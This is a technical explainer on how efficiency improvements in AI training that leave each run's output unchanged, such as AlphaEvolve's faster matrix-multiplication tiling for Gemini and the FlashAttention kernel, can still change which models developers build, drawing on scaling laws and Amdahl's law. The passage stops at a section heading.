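# How Efficiency Improvements in AI Training Indirectly Change What Gets Built

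## How faster training changes which models get built

Efficiency improvements in AI training let a developer train a model with less time, hardware or money. Some of them don't change the finished model. For example, an engineer might rewrite code so that the chips spend less time idle, which produces the same model sooner. The developer can then use the spare chip time for a larger model, a longer run or more experiments, so even these improvements may indirectly change which models get built.

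### Training runs and their budgets

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average error, called the loss. Developers measure the work of training, called compute, in arithmetic operations. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, or $C \approx 6ND$ for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations by this formula.

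They also note that a developer often knows its compute budget in advance, meaning how many accelerators (chips built for this kind of arithmetic) it can use and for how long. The number of operations this budget allows depends on the chips' peak speed and on utilization, the share of that peak speed the run achieves. Faster code raises utilization. Most of a run consists of calls to kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. A faster kernel can let the chips finish the same number of operations in fewer hours.

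A behavior-preserving improvement makes a program faster or cheaper to run while its output for the same input stays the same, exactly or within a stated tolerance. A behavior-altering improvement changes what a model learns or outputs, such as through a new training objective, architecture or dataset. Chinchilla, for example, used the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on four times as much text. The result was a different and better model. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, which was more than seven points above Gopher.

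Compiler writers have made a similar distinction for decades. *Code Improvement*, a set of course notes from LMU, says an optimization should ideally be safe, meaning the new code does the "same thing" as the old, and profitable, meaning the new code is smaller or faster. The notes rightly put "same thing" in quotation marks.

### Four standards of "the same"

The strictest standard is identical bits, meaning that every number in the output matches down to its last binary digit. This is hard to achieve because chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. For example, on a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the two small numbers are added first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

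*OPEN-1B* (2026), the record of a training run that outsiders can audit step by step, explains how this happens in hardware. A graphics chip (GPU) may split a long sum across thousands of lanes and combine the results in its own pattern, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. Most machine-learning software offers a "deterministic mode", which guarantees the same result only on the same machine. *CertiSum* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring identical values across repeated runs, different ways of dividing the model among chips, and chips from different vendors.

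Fixing the order of every sum reduces speed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab got bit-identical answers in 1,000 repeated runs of a small language model but lost about 61.5% of throughput. Another team later cut the loss to about 34%. An engineer who requires bit-identical results may therefore lose more speed than the efficiency improvement gained.

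A more practical standard is equality within a tolerance. The verifier, an automatic test of proposed changes, accepts a change only if the old and new outputs differ numerically by no more than that tolerance. The right tolerance depends on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) includes a sum whose result depends on the order of addition in a 16-bit format but not in a 32-bit one. Non-determinism also weakens kernel testing, as *CertiSum* notes. If the trusted old kernel gives slightly different bits each time, the tester has to allow for that variation, and a small bug can go undetected within it.

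Tiny differences can also grow over a long run. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs of the same configuration that differ only in rounding effects end with meaningfully different models, and a retrained model gets some examples wrong that the earlier model got right. Since repeating a run without changes can produce a different model, an improvement meant to preserve behavior over a whole training run should change the result no more than repeating the run would.

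Two programs can also be equivalent in distribution, meaning that, given the same prompt, each possible text is as likely to come from one as from the other. Their outputs can still differ, because a language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. Checking this kind of equivalence takes a proof or a great many samples, since a single pair of outputs can't settle it. The standard matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from text it has generated. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* mentions small mismatches between the software that generates the text and the software that trains on it. Because of these mismatches, developers who believed they were training on the current model's own output were in effect training on the output of a slightly different model.

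The loosest standard requires only the same final score. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The two classifiers can have different architectures and fail on different pictures, so an improvement that preserves only the final score is behavior-altering in the sense above.

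### The compiler that optimizes itself

Intuitively, improvements that preserve a program's behavior seem very unlikely to lead anywhere interesting. A compiler translates programmers' code into machine instructions, and an optimizing compiler also makes the translated program faster without changing what it computes. A compiler is itself a program, so it can be run on its own source code. The result is the same compiler, somewhat faster. Running the faster compiler on the source code again produces the same output as before, because the compiler runs faster but is no better at optimizing.

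In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the self-optimizing compiler to separate real feedback loops from apparent ones. He compares it to a man who earns 100,000 dollars a year, buys a single bond that pays 500 dollars a year, and spends the payments. After $t$ years the man has earned $100{,}500t$ dollars instead of $100{,}000t$, so his total earnings still grow linearly. If he started with 100,000 dollars in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would grow exponentially, as $e^{0.04t}$.

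Yudkowsky is right about compilers, but for a reason that doesn't apply to model training. An ordinary optimizing compiler produces the same code whether it takes one minute or two, so extra speed doesn't improve the product. A trained model's quality does depend on how much computation went into it, so faster training can produce a better model in the same amount of time.

Yudkowsky also suggests testing for feedback by adding some of the resource from outside and seeing whether output changes. As a thought experiment, he imagined Intel's engineers working with computers from ten years in the past or ten years in the future. He guessed that the time for chips to double in power would change from eighteen months to nineteen with the old computers or seventeen with the future ones, because computing speed was not what held the engineers back. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate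 a modern chip design on hardware that old. Model training requires less guesswork because researchers have measured how the loss changes as compute increases.

One part of the compiler intuition survives all this. If the developer pockets the saving, it has bought one bond.

### The argument in premises

The argument that behavior-preserving improvements change what developers build runs as follows.

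1. Each run is unchanged. With the same model size, data and settings, the improved program trains the same model, within tolerance. (Technical.)
2. The cost per run falls. (Technical.)
3. The developer's training budget does not fall in proportion. (A decision of the developer.)
4. Performance rises with compute. (Technical.)
5. So the developer builds a different model from the one that it would have built without the improvement. (Conclusion.)

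An engineer can check that the output is unchanged by running a verifier, and that training is faster by timing it. Dozens of papers have examined in experiments the claim that performance rises with compute. An engineer cannot check the claim about the budget by testing the code, because it depends on what people choose to do with saved compute, the computation that an efficiency improvement frees when the original task is done. This choice is the allocation decision. The developer can take a lower bill, train a larger model or train for longer, run more experiments, or serve more users. If it takes the whole saving as a lower bill, the conclusion is false even though the first two premises are true.

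Faster training can change a model indirectly by leaving the developer with spare compute for more experiments. Some experiments turn up new architectures or better data, which change how the model behaves.

Budgets can be expected to stay the same when training gets faster, partly because of how developers set them. If the budget is a certain number of chips for a certain number of weeks, as Hoffmann and colleagues describe, a faster kernel fits more operations into the same weeks and saves money only if the developer decides to stop early. Hoffmann and colleagues add that it is typically feasible to train a very large model only once, which gives the developer a reason to use all the time it has.

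The history of spending supports the same conclusion. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021, and they put the cost of training GPT-3 at about 4.6 million dollars in 2020 and that of GPT-4 at a reported 100 million in 2023. Training to a given level of performance became much cheaper over the same years. This does not prove that the savings caused the spending, since competition and the hope of profit could account for the growth on their own. When people use more of a resource because it has become cheaper, economists call the extra use a rebound effect. Establishing one here would take evidence about what particular developers did with particular savings, which DeepSeek's account of its V3 model begins to supply. But the argument holds even if the rebound doesn't cancel the whole saving, as long as part of the freed computation goes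 back into building models.

### Who gains from cheaper training

Pilz and colleagues give the most explicit model of what cheaper training does across a whole industry. They write performance $p$ as the result of two conversions. Hardware price performance $f_h$ turns an investment of $i$ dollars into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency $f_a$ turns operations into performance:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i)).$$

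Both functions improve over time, so the same investment buys a better model each year, as long as there is enough training data. A faster kernel fits best in the first function because it raises the number of useful operations a dollar buys, although that function is defined in terms of hardware.

An efficiency gain in training shifts the curve of model performance against investment, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model.

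The model has three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as a company that builds AI tools into its products, invest significantly without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. In the model, an AI system gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold, which nobody can afford to reach at first. After one round of efficiency gains the large investor reaches it, after a second the secondary actor does, and after a third an individual can. By then the large investor has moved further ahead, because the same gains helped it too. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, describe a critical period between the leader's discovery of a capability and its reproduction by many smaller groups, when governments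 and companies can prepare if the capability is dangerous.

This sequence rests on three assumptions, which the paper later relaxes: each actor's spending stays constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and nobody can use a model that someone else has trained. In practice, the leaders' spending has grown faster than anyone else's, which widens their lead. Leaders also keep many improvements to themselves, which matters a good deal for kernels. A private kernel gives its owner the performance effect but gives outsiders no access effect unless the owner publishes it or releases the models trained with it. Performance ceilings, however, narrow the lead. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader in that field gains almost nothing from cheaper training while the others catch up.

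The model's logic applies to behavior-preserving improvements, because it only requires that a dollar buy more. Its figures are harder to apply. According to figures Pilz and colleagues cite, the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Much of that reduction came from better architectures and training methods, so it is a poor guide to what faster code can achieve alone.

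### How much performance more compute buys

For language models, the usual measure of what compute buys is a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with $N$ is the loss added by limited model size, and the term with $D$ is that added by limited training. Together they make up the reducible loss, which more parameters, data and compute can remove. Their fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

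To see what compute alone buys, hold $C$ fixed and look for the best split between size and data. Since $D = C/6N$, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens, so one penalty shrinks while the other grows. At the lowest point a small change in $N$ makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}},$$

so at the best split the two penalties stand in a fixed ratio. Combining this with $C = 6ND$ yields

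$$N_{opt} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{opt} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out in its version of the derivation, the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with the budget. Now put $N_{opt}$ back into the size penalty. It becomes proportional to $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, and the data penalty, being in fixed ratio to it, has to shrink at the same rate. The loss at the best split is therefore

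$$L(C) = E + K\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.62} \approx 0.15,$$

with $K$ a constant. The exponent is small: doubling the compute removes only about a tenth of the reducible loss.

The figure of 0.15 needs correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and color of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The new fit gave $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$, from which the same calculation gives $\gamma \approx 0.18$. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early because the software averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, as one of the original lead authors confirmed. The new fit also agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla, whereas the old fit implied about 70.

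*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a fit for another body of text, with both exponents set equal at 0.353, which gives 0.18 as well. This fit also relies on data points from Hoffmann's team, so it is not an independent experiment.

The refit also raised the estimated irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. The new curve falls faster but leaves less loss to remove through scaling. At Chinchilla's own model size and data, the reducible loss is about 0.16 under the new fit, compared with about 0.23 under the original fit (before rounding).

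Such curves may be unreliable beyond the runs they were fitted to. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula predicted the loss of larger runs poorly, and the errors grew as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widened. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices in training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. The argument about efficiency depends less on the exact exponent than on its sign, because any positive exponent means that extra compute, well spent, lowers the loss. The size of the exponent determines whether a given speed-up makes a noticeable difference.

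The derivation also assumes that the developer wants the lowest possible loss for its training budget, which is often not the case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers deliberately train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model costs less to run afterwards. A developer that uses its saved compute this way keeps $N$ fixed and reduces only the data penalty. The size penalty stays the same and eventually makes up most of the remaining penalty.

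Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, a quantitative measure such as loss, from its capabilities, the things it can do in the world, such as solving a programming problem. Performance improves continuously with compute, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. A developer that puts its saved compute into a longer run can therefore forecast the new model's loss with more confidence than its capabilities.

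## AlphaEvolve and the one percent cut in Gemini's training time

Applying the scaling formula to a real case requires measuring how much an improvement shortened a training run. Google DeepMind published such a measurement in May 2025. Its engineers had used AlphaEvolve, a system built on Google's Gemini language models, to rewrite a small part of the software that trains Gemini, and this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) explains how the system works and reports other uses of it inside Google.

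### How AlphaEvolve searches for better code

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the blocks of code that it may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The first program can be crude as long as it runs. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few other programs as inspiration.
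2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, together with any background material from the engineer.
3. A language model answers with an edit, usually a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. Promising programs enter the database and can become parents in turn.

The 2025 AlphaEvolve system used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to produce many candidates and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, to produce occasional better ones. Because many candidates fail, the engineer can arrange the tests in stages, running those that need the least compute first and dropping programs that fail. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied the system to encryption software and returned only the top-ranked correct programs to the database.

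*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying mutations and the evaluator selecting which programs survive. The database keeps a varied population as well as the current best program, because a slower program may contain an idea that leads to a faster one a few edits later. When Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time instead of its own earlier successes, results were significantly worse on both mathematical problems they tried.

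AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a computer can score the solutions, which Novikov and colleagues call its main limitation. Running time is easy to score, so the method suits efficiency work well. But it isn't limited to improvements that preserve behavior. In the paper's illustration, the system edits the architecture of an image classifier, and the classifier's accuracy is one of the scores. Whether an improvement preserves behavior depends on which blocks of code the engineer marks for editing and what the evaluator measures.

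### Cutting a matrix multiplication into tiles

For Gemini, engineers let AlphaEvolve change one rule in an important matrix multiplication kernel. The matrices in a large model don't fit into a chip's small, fast memory, so the kernel cuts them into rectangular blocks called tiles, loads a few at a time, multiplies them and adds up the results.

The size of the tiles determines how much data has to move. Suppose the kernel multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices using $b \times b$ tiles. Each tile of the result needs $n/b$ pairs of input tiles, and each pair holds $2b^2$ numbers. Since the result has $(n/b)^2$ tiles, the total number of values loaded is

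$$\left(\frac{n}{b}\right)^2 \times \frac{n}{b} \times 2b^2 = \frac{2n^3}{b}.$$

With $n = 4096$, tiles of width 128 require about 1.07 billion loads, and tiles of width 256 require half as many. Both widths require $n^3$ multiplications, about 69 billion. Larger tiles stop helping once they no longer fit in the fast memory.

A tiling heuristic is a rule that takes the shapes of the matrices and returns a tile size. Writing a good one is hard because the best size also depends on the chip's multiplication unit, the memory that neighboring operations need, and details of the compiler. Engineers can have a program try many sizes, but they have to repeat the search whenever the shapes change, which interrupts research. Or they can write a rule by hand, which takes a lot of expert time.

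Changing the tile size doesn't change the result of the multiplication mathematically. Each entry of the result is a sum of products, such as $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + a_3b_3 + a_4b_4$. With tiles of width two, the kernel computes $(a_1b_1 + a_2b_2) + (a_3b_3 + a_4b_4)$, which is the same sum grouped differently. Novikov and colleagues therefore describe the kernel as correct by construction, because a bad heuristic can make it slow but can't change what it computes. On real hardware, the new grouping can change how the sums round, so the outputs of the old and new kernels should match within a tolerance but perhaps not bit for bit.

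Other uses of AlphaEvolve lack this guarantee. When it rewrote compiler-generated code directly, the team had to compare each candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed the final version.

### The reported gains

The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users. AlphaEvolve used half of them to search for a faster rule, scoring each candidate by its running time on Google's AI chips (TPUs), and the team used the other half to check that the new rule worked on shapes outside the search. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

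Google gave two estimates of the engineering time saved. Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve cut several months of work to days of automated experiments, whereas the company's announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gave the earlier time as weeks. Preparing a search can also take a long time. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Kernel work probably needs less preparation, since the goal is just a shorter running time.

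AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of Google's data centers. A scheduler assigns incoming jobs to machines, and it wastes capacity when a machine runs out of memory while its processors still have room, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve produced a short scoring rule for choosing among the machines that can run a job:

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. The sum $m/c + c/m$ is smallest when $c = m$, so the rule favors machines where the job would take similar shares of both resources. For example, a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes scores $-3$ on a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, but about $-4.9$ on one with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free.

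After testing the rule in a simulator, Google introduced it across all its data centers and found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This figure covers all of Google's computing, and AI training is only part of that.

Outsiders have not been able to check these results. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) called the efficiency gains impressive but wrote that Google had given too little information for him to evaluate them. He asked the team to publish how much human time, how many attempts and how much computation its results had taken. The net saving is the resources saved by the 1% cut minus those used in the search.

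### Working backwards with Amdahl's law

A 23% faster kernel saved only 1% of training time because the kernel accounts for a small part of the run. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl set out the general argument in 1967. If a part of a program takes a share $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole program becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast, and the share of time saved is $p(1 - 1/s)$. Novikov and colleagues don't give the kernel's share of Gemini's training time, but the formula allows an estimate. With $s = 1.23$ and a saving of 0.01,

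$$p = \frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} \approx 0.053.$$

So the kernel took about 5% of the training time. The estimate is rough. Google's 1% could have been rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, which would put the kernel's share between about 3% and 8%. The 23% speedup is also an average over matrix shapes, and the shapes that take up most of the kernel's time may have gained more or less.

Amdahl's law also limits what further work on this kernel could achieve. Even if the kernel took no time, training would be only about 5% shorter than it was before AlphaEvolve. To cut more than that, engineers have to find savings in the other 95% of the run.

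### What one percent buys

Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson instead calculated speed-ups by assuming that the job grows with the computing resources available, as it does when a developer reinvests its saving.

Suppose the Gemini team kept its training budget and used the spare 1% of time to extend the same run. It could then do $1/0.99 \approx 1.01$ times as much computation. At the best split between model size and data, the exponent in the original Chinchilla fit is 0.154 to three decimal places, so the new reducible loss is

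$$1.0101^{-0.154} \approx 0.9985$$

of the old one, a reduction of about 0.15%. With the exponent of 0.18 from the later refit, it is 0.18%.

For a model the size of Chinchilla, 1% more compute means about 0.3 billion more parameters (on top of 70 billion) and 8 billion more tokens (on top of 1.4 trillion). The loss falls by less than 0.0004, which may well be smaller than the difference between two repeats of the same run. The same formula implies that Chinchilla's reducible loss was about a sixth lower than Gopher's, and one AlphaEvolve-sized cut gives about a hundredth of that improvement.

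If each cut removes 1% of the remaining training time, 69 cuts halve the total, since $0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$. A fixed budget then pays for twice the compute, which lowers reducible loss by about 10%.

By Amdahl's law, though, this kernel could supply only about five of those 69 cuts, so the rest would have to come from across the training software. Even a 23% speed-up of every part of the run would lower reducible loss by only about 3%. Doubling the run's speed would take more than three such speed-ups.

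These conversions assume that the budget is fixed, all the savings go into one run, and the data grows along with the model. The last assumption has little effect for a model at the best split between size and data. From there, a small amount of extra compute lowers the loss equally whether it goes into size or data, and doubling the compute by increasing only one of them still removes between 9% and 10% of the reducible loss. The gain is smaller for a model far from the best split. If a developer has trained a small model on ten times the ideal number of tokens, extending the run by 1% lowers reducible loss by about 0.11%.

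The exponent also may not apply to Gemini, since the Chinchilla formula can be unreliable for runs much larger than those used to fit it. Other fits have extrapolated well, though. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

The result depends most on the assumption that all the savings go into one run. A team could instead use them for a separate experiment. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so 1% of Chinchilla's compute is enough to train a model a tenth of its size on a tenth of its data, or 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens. The team could use this smaller model to test a new architecture or mix of data. If the test succeeds, the next large model could improve by much more than 0.15%, but the scaling formula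 can't predict whether it will.

AlphaEvolve also runs on the models whose training it speeds up, and Novikov and colleagues found that it performs better as the language model improves. If Google turns the saved time into a better model, this creates a feedback loop, unlike the compiler that optimizes itself. At 0.15% per cut, the loop is very weak. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that each turn of the loop takes months.

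### What Google did with the saving

In its publications on AlphaEvolve from May 2025 to July 2026, Google did not say how the Gemini team used the saved training time. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 announcement that in AI development every efficiency gain "translates to considerable savings". This suggests a lower bill, but it would also be true if the team reinvested everything it saved. VentureBeat presented the result as millions saved in computing costs in the headline of *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*.

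Google was more specific about the data centers, saying in its announcement that the recovered capacity lets them complete more tasks with the same computing resources. Novikov and colleagues added that it helps meet growing demand for compute without a proportional increase in resources. So the extra capacity gets used, although part of the benefit may be that Google buys fewer new machines. Neither source says how much of the recovered capacity goes to training AI models.

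The only reallocation Novikov and colleagues describe for the kernel is of engineers, who no longer spend months tuning tile sizes and can work on what they call more strategic, higher-level optimization problems. This shift could affect future models more than the saved chip time does, but Google has not published a measurement of its effect.

The later reports contain no new figure for Gemini's training time. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, December 2025) repeated the 23%, 1% and 0.7% figures. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in the design of its next TPUs. The system had also taken two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding which recently used data to keep in a cache. Google did not express these further efficiency gains as training time saved or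 say what it did with the savings.

If Google's own measurements are right, the case is good evidence that AI-written code can make a frontier training run cheaper without changing its mathematics. It provides very little evidence about whether Google then trained a different model, which is the part of the argument that depends on the developer's decision.

Google's customers have been more open about this. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines and also got a better model. Klarna's engineers credited deep changes to the architecture, so this improvement was behavior-altering, and the speed-up can't be separated from the change in the model. Substrate, a semiconductor company, made its chip-manufacturing software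 several times faster and could then run much larger simulations. This is a clear example of reinvestment, though it increased the size of simulations rather than of an AI model.

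## FlashAttention: the same calculation on longer inputs

A 1% cut in training time is too small to show up in a finished model. But FlashAttention, a kernel from 2022, cut the training time of one small language model from 4.7 days to 2.7. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) also reported what they trained with the time saved. Google has not reported this for Gemini.

### The table that attention builds

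Attention is the step in which a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, combines information from different places in its input. For each token the model computes three lists of $d$ numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. To get it, the model multiplies the query of $i$ and the key of $j$ entry by entry and adds up the products. A function called softmax then turns the scores for token $i$ into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

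$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

An input of $N$ tokens has $N^2$ scores. The standard implementation writes them all to memory as a table, reads the table back to apply the softmax, writes the weights as a second table, and reads that one to average the values.

At two bytes per entry, one table takes 8 MB for an input of 2,000 tokens and 8.2 GB for an input of 64,000, so an input 32 times as long makes the table 1,024 times as large. Each layer also runs several copies of the calculation side by side, called attention heads, and needs a separate table for every head and every text in the batch. With 8 heads and 16 texts of 64,000 tokens, a single layer would need about a terabyte. The A100, the chip Dao and colleagues mainly used, has 40 or 80 GB of memory.

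Moving the table also takes time. An A100's main memory transfers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. The small memories next to its processing units are about ten times faster, but each holds only 192 kilobytes. The standard implementation spends much of its running time moving the table between main memory and these small memories.

### Blocks and running totals

FlashAttention loads a block of keys and values into fast memory, then goes through the queries block by block. For each pair of blocks, it computes the attention scores, updates a few running totals for each query, and discards the scores, so it never writes out the full table.

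The difficulty is the softmax, which divides by a sum over the whole row, and the kernel doesn't have that sum until it reaches the last block. It can correct for this as it goes. Take one query and four keys for which $e^{s}$ is 1, 3, 2 and 4, with values 10, 20, 30 and 40. The standard method gives

$$\frac{1 \cdot 10 + 3 \cdot 20 + 2 \cdot 30 + 4 \cdot 40}{1+3+2+4} = \frac{290}{10} = 29.$$

With blocks of two, the first block gives a sum of 4 and an output of $70/4 = 17.5$. The second block adds 6 to the sum and 220 to the weighted total. The kernel multiplies the old output by the old sum, adds the second block's weighted total and divides by the new sum: $(4 \times 17.5 + 220)/10 = 29$.

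Real kernels need one more running total. Exponentials grow so fast that a score of 89 or more overflows common number formats, as Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need $O(n^2)$ Memory*, point out. Programs therefore subtract the largest score in the row from every score, which scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally and leaves the weights alone. A kernel that works in blocks knows only the largest score so far, $m$. When a new block raises it to $m'$, the kernel shrinks its old totals by $e^{m-m'}$. With $\ell$ for the running sum, $O$ for the running output, and $\tilde\ell$ and $\tilde a$ for the new block's sum and weighted total (both computed with $m'$), the update is

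$$\ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \tilde\ell, \qquad O' = \frac{e^{m-m'}\,\ell\, O + \tilde a}{\ell'}.$$

Dao and colleagues prove by induction that, after each block, the output equals attention over all the keys read so far. After the last block, it therefore equals ordinary attention. On a real chip, the two match only up to rounding, as with AlphaEvolve's tiles.

The measured differences from standard attention are small. Rabe and Staats published a similar algorithm about half a year before FlashAttention and found that its outputs on inputs of 16,384 tokens differed from the standard ones by at most $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$. When Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, its validation scores were almost the same throughout training with FlashAttention as with standard software.

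Rabe and Staats could compare the new implementation's output with the standard one's only on inputs where the standard one fitted in memory. At 65,536 tokens, the standard one ran out of memory. For the longest inputs, the evidence that the two compute the same function is the proof and the tests on shorter inputs.

### More arithmetic in less time

Training a model also involves working backwards from the loss to find how to adjust each parameter. This backward pass needs the attention weights again. The standard implementation keeps the table of weights for this. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the running totals for each token, and recomputes the weights block by block.

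The recomputation adds arithmetic, but the program runs faster. For the attention step of GPT-2 medium on inputs of 1,024 tokens, operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, while main-memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Under a legal threshold based on every operation the chips perform, the faster run would count as slightly larger.

A rough count explains the fall in traffic. If the fast memory holds $M$ numbers, a block can contain about $M/d$ keys, so the kernel needs about $Nd/M$ blocks. For each block it reads all $N$ queries, which is $Nd$ numbers. The total is

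$$Nd \times \frac{Nd}{M} = \frac{N^2 d^2}{M},$$

compared with roughly $N^2$ for the standard method. With $d = 64$ and room for about 50,000 numbers, $d^2/M$ is about a twelfth. The count ignores constant factors, but it is close to the ninefold reduction that Dao and colleagues measured. It also explains why they saw smaller speed-ups with $d = 128$, where $d^2$ is four times as large.

With FlashAttention, memory use grows in proportion to input length, but running time still grows with the square of that length. In the paper's benchmark, increasing the input from 2,048 to 65,536 tokens raised memory use 32-fold, from 0.42 to 13.4 GB, and running time about 980-fold.

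### Spending the saving on longer inputs

The size of FlashAttention's speed-up depended on the software it replaced. BERT-large, a model that fills in missing words, reached a target accuracy in 17.4 minutes with FlashAttention and 20.0 minutes with Nvidia's record-setting code. Training GPT-2 small took 9.5 days with the popular HuggingFace software, 4.7 days with Nvidia's faster Megatron-LM and 2.7 days with FlashAttention.

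Dao and colleagues then used part of the saved time to train GPT-2 small on longer inputs. They measured quality by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Software | Input length (tokens) | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 1,024 | 4.7 days | 18.2 |
| FlashAttention | 1,024 | 2.7 days | 18.2 |
| FlashAttention | 2,048 | 3.0 days | 17.6 |
| FlashAttention | 4,096 | 3.6 days | 17.5 |

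The first two rows show a behavior-preserving improvement, with the same input length and perplexity but less training time. The last row shows an allocation decision. The team used 0.9 of the two days it had saved to train a better model, which still took less time than training the old one with Megatron-LM.

The drop from 18.2 to 17.5 lowers the loss by about 0.04. That is roughly a hundred times what a Chinchilla-sized model would gain from 1% more compute, although the comparison is loose because the models and texts differ. Longer inputs are a separate way for cheaper training to improve a model, and the Chinchilla formula could not have predicted this gain because input length isn't one of its variables.

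Longer inputs also helped with long documents, though less evenly. Dao and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an existing language model, to label hospital discharge notes and cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The score on the notes rose from 52.8 with inputs of 512 tokens to 57.1 with 16,384, after a dip at 1,024. The score on the court cases rose from 72.2 at 512 tokens to 80.7 at 8,192, then fell to 79.2 at 16,384.

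### Path-X and Path-256

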